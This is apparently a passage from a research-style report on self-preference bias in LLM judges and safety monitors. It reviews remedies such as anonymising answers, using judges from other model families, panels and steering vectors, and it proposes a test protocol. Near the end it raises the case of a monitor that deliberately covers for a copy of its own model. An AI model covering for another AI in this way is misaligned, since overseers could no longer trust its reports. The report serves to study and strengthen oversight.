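Removing names from the answers takes almost no effort and is worth doing because labels sway some judges. But it won't achieve much alone. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, the judges were about as biased without names as with them.

A judge can also identify an answer's author from the text, so Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried disguising it. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a reason for each answer. An outside model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, and the judge then compared that answer with another model's. The table covers cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right.

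| Judge | Chose the right answer, original wording | Chose the right answer, two words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

The disguise helped every judge a little, but three of the four still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. It's also unclear whether it helped by hiding the author, because Mistral improved the most even though its accuracy at recognising its own answers started at only 8.3% and barely fell.

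A more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased the other model's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style, made the judge choose its own wrong answer more often. Mahbub and Feng think this happens because, without differences in style, the judge picks the answer it agrees with.

Much of what they were trying to remove may not have been self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiment, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of winning, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Two smaller judges slightly preferred the other models' wrong answers to their own.

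Replacing words can also make a judge less accurate. When the cases where the judge's own answer was right are included, six of nine judges became more accurate overall, but DeepSeek-V3 became 2.8 points less accurate. The developer also has to know which answer is the judge's, since Mahbub and Feng didn't test changing both answers.

### A judge from another family

A judge that wrote none of the answers can't favour its own, and if it's unrelated to all the models being compared, it can't favour its family either. But using one may mean paying a second supplier and sending it confidential work. The new judge can still share the supervised model's errors, and it may have worse problems. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, Gemma picked a different winner in 78.8% of comparisons when the answers swapped places, so a judge like that would be a worse choice than a mildly biased one.

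Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference when judges compared two answers side by side than when they scored each answer separately or checked it against a list of criteria. A developer who has to use a related judge should probably avoid side-by-side comparisons.

### Panels

Averaging several judges' scores reduces errors that differ between them, but not a preference they share. Suppose model A's answer deserves 7.0 points and model B's deserves 7.2, and judges from A's family add half a point to A's answers. On average, such a judge gives A 7.5 and B 7.2. If the gap between its two scores varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the judge prefers A's answer 62% of the time, though it is worse.

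If these judges' random errors are independent, averaging nine of their scores cuts the error to a third but leaves the half-point bonus unchanged. The panel then prefers A's answer 82% of the time, so adding judges has made the wrong result more likely.

With three judges from A's family, three from B's and three from neither, the bonuses cancel if B's family favours B as much as A's family favours A. The panel then prefers the worse answer only 27% of the time. But judges from different families share errors, so this figure is optimistic and a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it looks. If the nine judges provide only as much information as 2.2 independent ones, as in the panel Kohli studied, the panel prefers the worse answer 38% of the time, not much better than the 42% for one unbiased judge.

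Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges, each from a different family, on simple instructions with known answers. The vote was at least as accurate as each judge and less biased, but some self-preference remained. Including good judges helped more than including judges from varied families. Dropping the criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced the bias further, although this also changes what the test measures.

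Every judge adds cost, so I expect most developers to get more from two or three strong judges than from nine mixed ones.

### Breaking the judgment into parts

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by changing only the prompt. They asked the judge to choose the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity) rather than overall, and the answer that won on most of them was selected. In four judges with a strong preference for their own answers, this reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, and the judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. Asking the judges to reason before choosing didn't reliably help.

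One model accounts for much of the average reduction in bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three models' bias must have fallen by only about 10% to 19% on average, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure. The paper also describes the original prompt in two ways, as a direct choice between two answers and as separate scores out of ten, so it's hard to tell which part of the change helped. The longer judgments also cost more to run.

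### Checks tied to evidence

In MirageCheck, the procedure by Jin and colleagues, the same model answers a neutral question about the image instead of judging the proposed answer directly.

The researchers compared it with several other methods. In one, the model solved the problem again without seeing the proposed answer. In another, called SGV, it wrote down what it saw in the image before reading the answer. The table shows averages across six models and five datasets, and the middle column is calculated from the other two. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing would score 50%.

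| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verification | 72.9% | 84.0% | 55.5% |
| Solving again | 89.6% | 94.8% | 52.6% |
| SGV | 58.9% | 74.5% | 57.8% |
| MirageCheck | 39.5% | 62.0% | 61.2% |

The paper reports that MirageCheck reduces false acceptance by 14.6 points compared with SGV, its strongest competitor, although the averages in the paper's main table differ by 19.4 points. The reduction is large either way, but MirageCheck also rejects 38% of correct answers, compared with 16% for ordinary verification.

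Whether that's worthwhile depends on what happens to rejected answers. These models got about 41% of questions right on their first attempt. At that accuracy, about 45% of the answers that ordinary verification accepts would be correct, compared with about 52% of those that MirageCheck accepts. This is an improvement, but passing either check isn't enough reason to rely on a medical answer.

Solving the problem again did worst because the model usually repeated its error and then accepted the answer because the two matched. Having the image available wasn't enough either, since ordinary verifiers' verdicts apparently depended little on its details. When the researchers replaced it with a similar one from the same dataset, these verifiers still accepted 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70% of the correct ones. In a smaller test of MirageCheck, removing the step that identifies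 what to look for raised false acceptance from 53% to 72%.

MirageCheck still relies on the model to read the image. Where a developer can run a program's tests or look up an answer, that is usually a better check because the result doesn't depend on the supervisor's opinion, though tests can only catch errors in what they cover.

### Changing the judge itself

Developers with access to a model's weights can also change how it judges. *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own news summaries with those of GPT-3.5. Three models from other families provided the reference verdicts.

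The researchers recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers $h$, during biased and unbiased judgments. The difference between the two averages gives a steering vector:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{unbiased}} - \bar h_{\text{biased}}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the model's activity while it judges pushes that activity towards the unbiased pattern. The researchers also found a second vector by optimisation, adjusting its numbers until the judge changed its biased verdicts. They compared the two vectors with a reminder in the prompt and with DPO, the training method that makes preferred responses more likely. The table shows how many verdicts each method reversed when the judge didn't know who had written the summaries, except that the paper gives only one result each for the reminder and DPO.

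| Method | Wrongly chose its own summary | Rightly chose its own summary | Rightly chose GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Steering, average difference | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, optimised | 97% | 47% | 50% |

A perfect remedy would reverse 100% of the verdicts in the first column and none in the other two. The 97% alone doesn't show that a remedy works, because a judge that always chose GPT-3.5's summary would score 100%, 100% and 0%. The first steering vector's scores are close to those, so it seems to have replaced a preference for the judge's own summaries with a preference for GPT-3.5's.

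DPO corrected fewer biased verdicts but overturned far fewer correct ones. Its results may be inflated, because the researchers trained it on "all examples" of the three kinds, which could include those used in the test. Strangely, the reminder reversed every justified choice of the judge's own summary and no unjustified ones. These results come from one small judge and one kind of task, so I wouldn't use steering in a working system without checking how many correct verdicts it overturns.

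### What developers do now

Many evaluations still use judges related to the models they test. Ansari and colleagues cite a review that found OpenAI's models are the most common judges in medical AI benchmarking. In their own study, the two GPT judges had the largest biases. The Inspect toolkit also still has models grade their own outputs by default.

*CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, grades answers with a weighted panel of three leading models, including answers from those same models. The weighted panel agreed somewhat better with human annotators than an equally weighted one (0.55 against 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement). *CAREBench* also checked for self-preference by looking for judges that gave their own family a lower failure rate than other families, and found no strong pattern. But a judge could be lenient towards its own family and still pass this check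 if that family's answers were worse.

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on the other's models. An outside company has less reason to overlook a problem, and it uses different tests. But if one company's model grades both companies' models, the comparison can still favour that company.

In Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for automated audits, an auditor model talks to the model under test, and a judge model scores the transcript. The user can choose a different model for each role, so an audit of Claude doesn't need a Claude judge. Using two judges from different families on the same transcripts would show how much the scores depend on the judge.

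Coding agents have moved towards separate reviewers. Claude Code's auto mode has another model review commands before they run, and Anthropic recommends reviewing code in a separate context. Separating the reviewer addresses a model's leniency towards its own turn in the conversation, but a reviewer from the same family may still share the agent's errors. Claude Code's subagents use the same model as the main agent by default, according to its documentation.

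### A test protocol

A developer choosing between supervisors should begin by having every candidate supervisor check the work of every model, including its own. The developer should then compare different supervisors on the same work. When Awuni and colleagues instead compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for others, the result correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the family's answers.

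The supervised models should produce new work for the test, in the format the finished system will use. If a monitor will review actions within the conversation that produced them, it should also do so in the test, because stored examples from other models can hide its leniency towards its own actions.

Each item also needs a verdict that doesn't come from the supervisors. Tests and answer keys are best. For open-ended work, Yang and colleagues paid $77.81 for two AI judges to score 2,000 answers and estimated that human ratings would cost $5,000 to $7,500. A sensible compromise is to have AI judges from uninvolved model families score most of the work and people score a random sample, to show how far off the AI verdicts are.

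With those verdicts, the developer can report four numbers for every cell of the table: how often the supervisor accepts correct work, how often it accepts wrong work, and the number of items used to calculate each rate. The developer should keep the same-model cells separate, since averaging them with the rest can hide a serious problem in one model. Pairs from the same family should also have their own average.

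A judge that compares answers may pick its own wrong answer because it favors its own answers or because it can't solve the problem. To tell which, a developer can use the control by Roytburg and colleagues, which replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge gives its own error a 40% chance of beating the correct answer and the other model's error a 35% chance, its self-preference is 5 percentage points. The other 35 points reflect its weakness as a judge. They matter just as much to someone relying on the verdict, but switching to an equally weak judge won't fix them.

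Judges that compare answers should see each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge has a real preference between two answers but is noisy, and picks the one it prefers with probability $p$ each time. The chance that swapping the order changes the winner is

$$2p(1-p) \le 0.5$$

So if more than half of the verdicts change, this kind of noise can't fully explain it, and the judge must be responding to the order. If the judge ignored the content and picked the first answer with probability $q$, its verdicts would change at a rate of $q^2+(1-q)^2$. Under that assumption, Gemma's 78.8% corresponds to picking the first answer about 88% of the time.

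Counting the reversed pairs as ties removes this effect, but also hides any real preference in them. When Awuni and colleagues kept only the pairs with consistent verdicts, the family preference rose from 6.7 to 21.1 points. Those pairs are an unusual set, so the larger figure isn't a corrected estimate. Still, when a judge reverses many verdicts, a small measured bias isn't good evidence that its real preference is small.

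Low bias is also of little use if the judge can't tell good answers from bad. Yang and colleagues gave each judge 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. Kimi K2 Thinking picked the better answer 51% of the time, about as often as it would by guessing, so there was no point in measuring its bias.

Finally, the test needs enough errors and repeated runs. If a verifier accepts about 30% of wrong answers, a sample of 100 wrong answers gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and 500 gives about 4. A model that is right 95% of the time has to answer 10,000 questions to produce 500 errors. Needing so many questions is the main practical obstacle to testing strong models, and using harder questions is usually the easiest way to reduce that number. Running each item three times shows how much the verdicts vary by chance, but doesn't replace new items.

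### Grading, monitoring and improving a harness

For grading, the choice of judge depends mainly on what the scores will decide. A developer picking the best of several drafts from one model can use a copy of that model as the judge if it ranks them well. A comparison between that model and a competitor needs judges from neither family, or a panel that gives both families equal weight. The developer should publish each judge's results, and treat a narrow win as a tie if removing one judge erases it.

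For safety monitoring, missed problems matter more than average scores. I'd start with the strongest monitor available, show it each action in a new conversation, and set the threshold using harmful actions that the supervised model produced. If the budget allows a second monitor, it should come from another model family and review the same actions independently. Either monitor alone should be able to send an action to a person, as long as people can handle the false alarms. The evidence is weaker here than for grading. The best measurements of how often models accept their own errors come from small models answering medical questions, and none of the remedies above was tested against a monitor that deliberately covers for its copy.

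Lin and colleagues found no clear advantage for copies in improving a harness, so a developer has little reason to pay extra for either a copy or a different model. The developer can start with the cheapest competent optimiser, let it see the full failure records, and keep only edits that raise the score on tasks it hasn't seen. If the score stops rising, the developer can try a different optimiser for a few rounds at little cost and use the task results to judge whether it helped.
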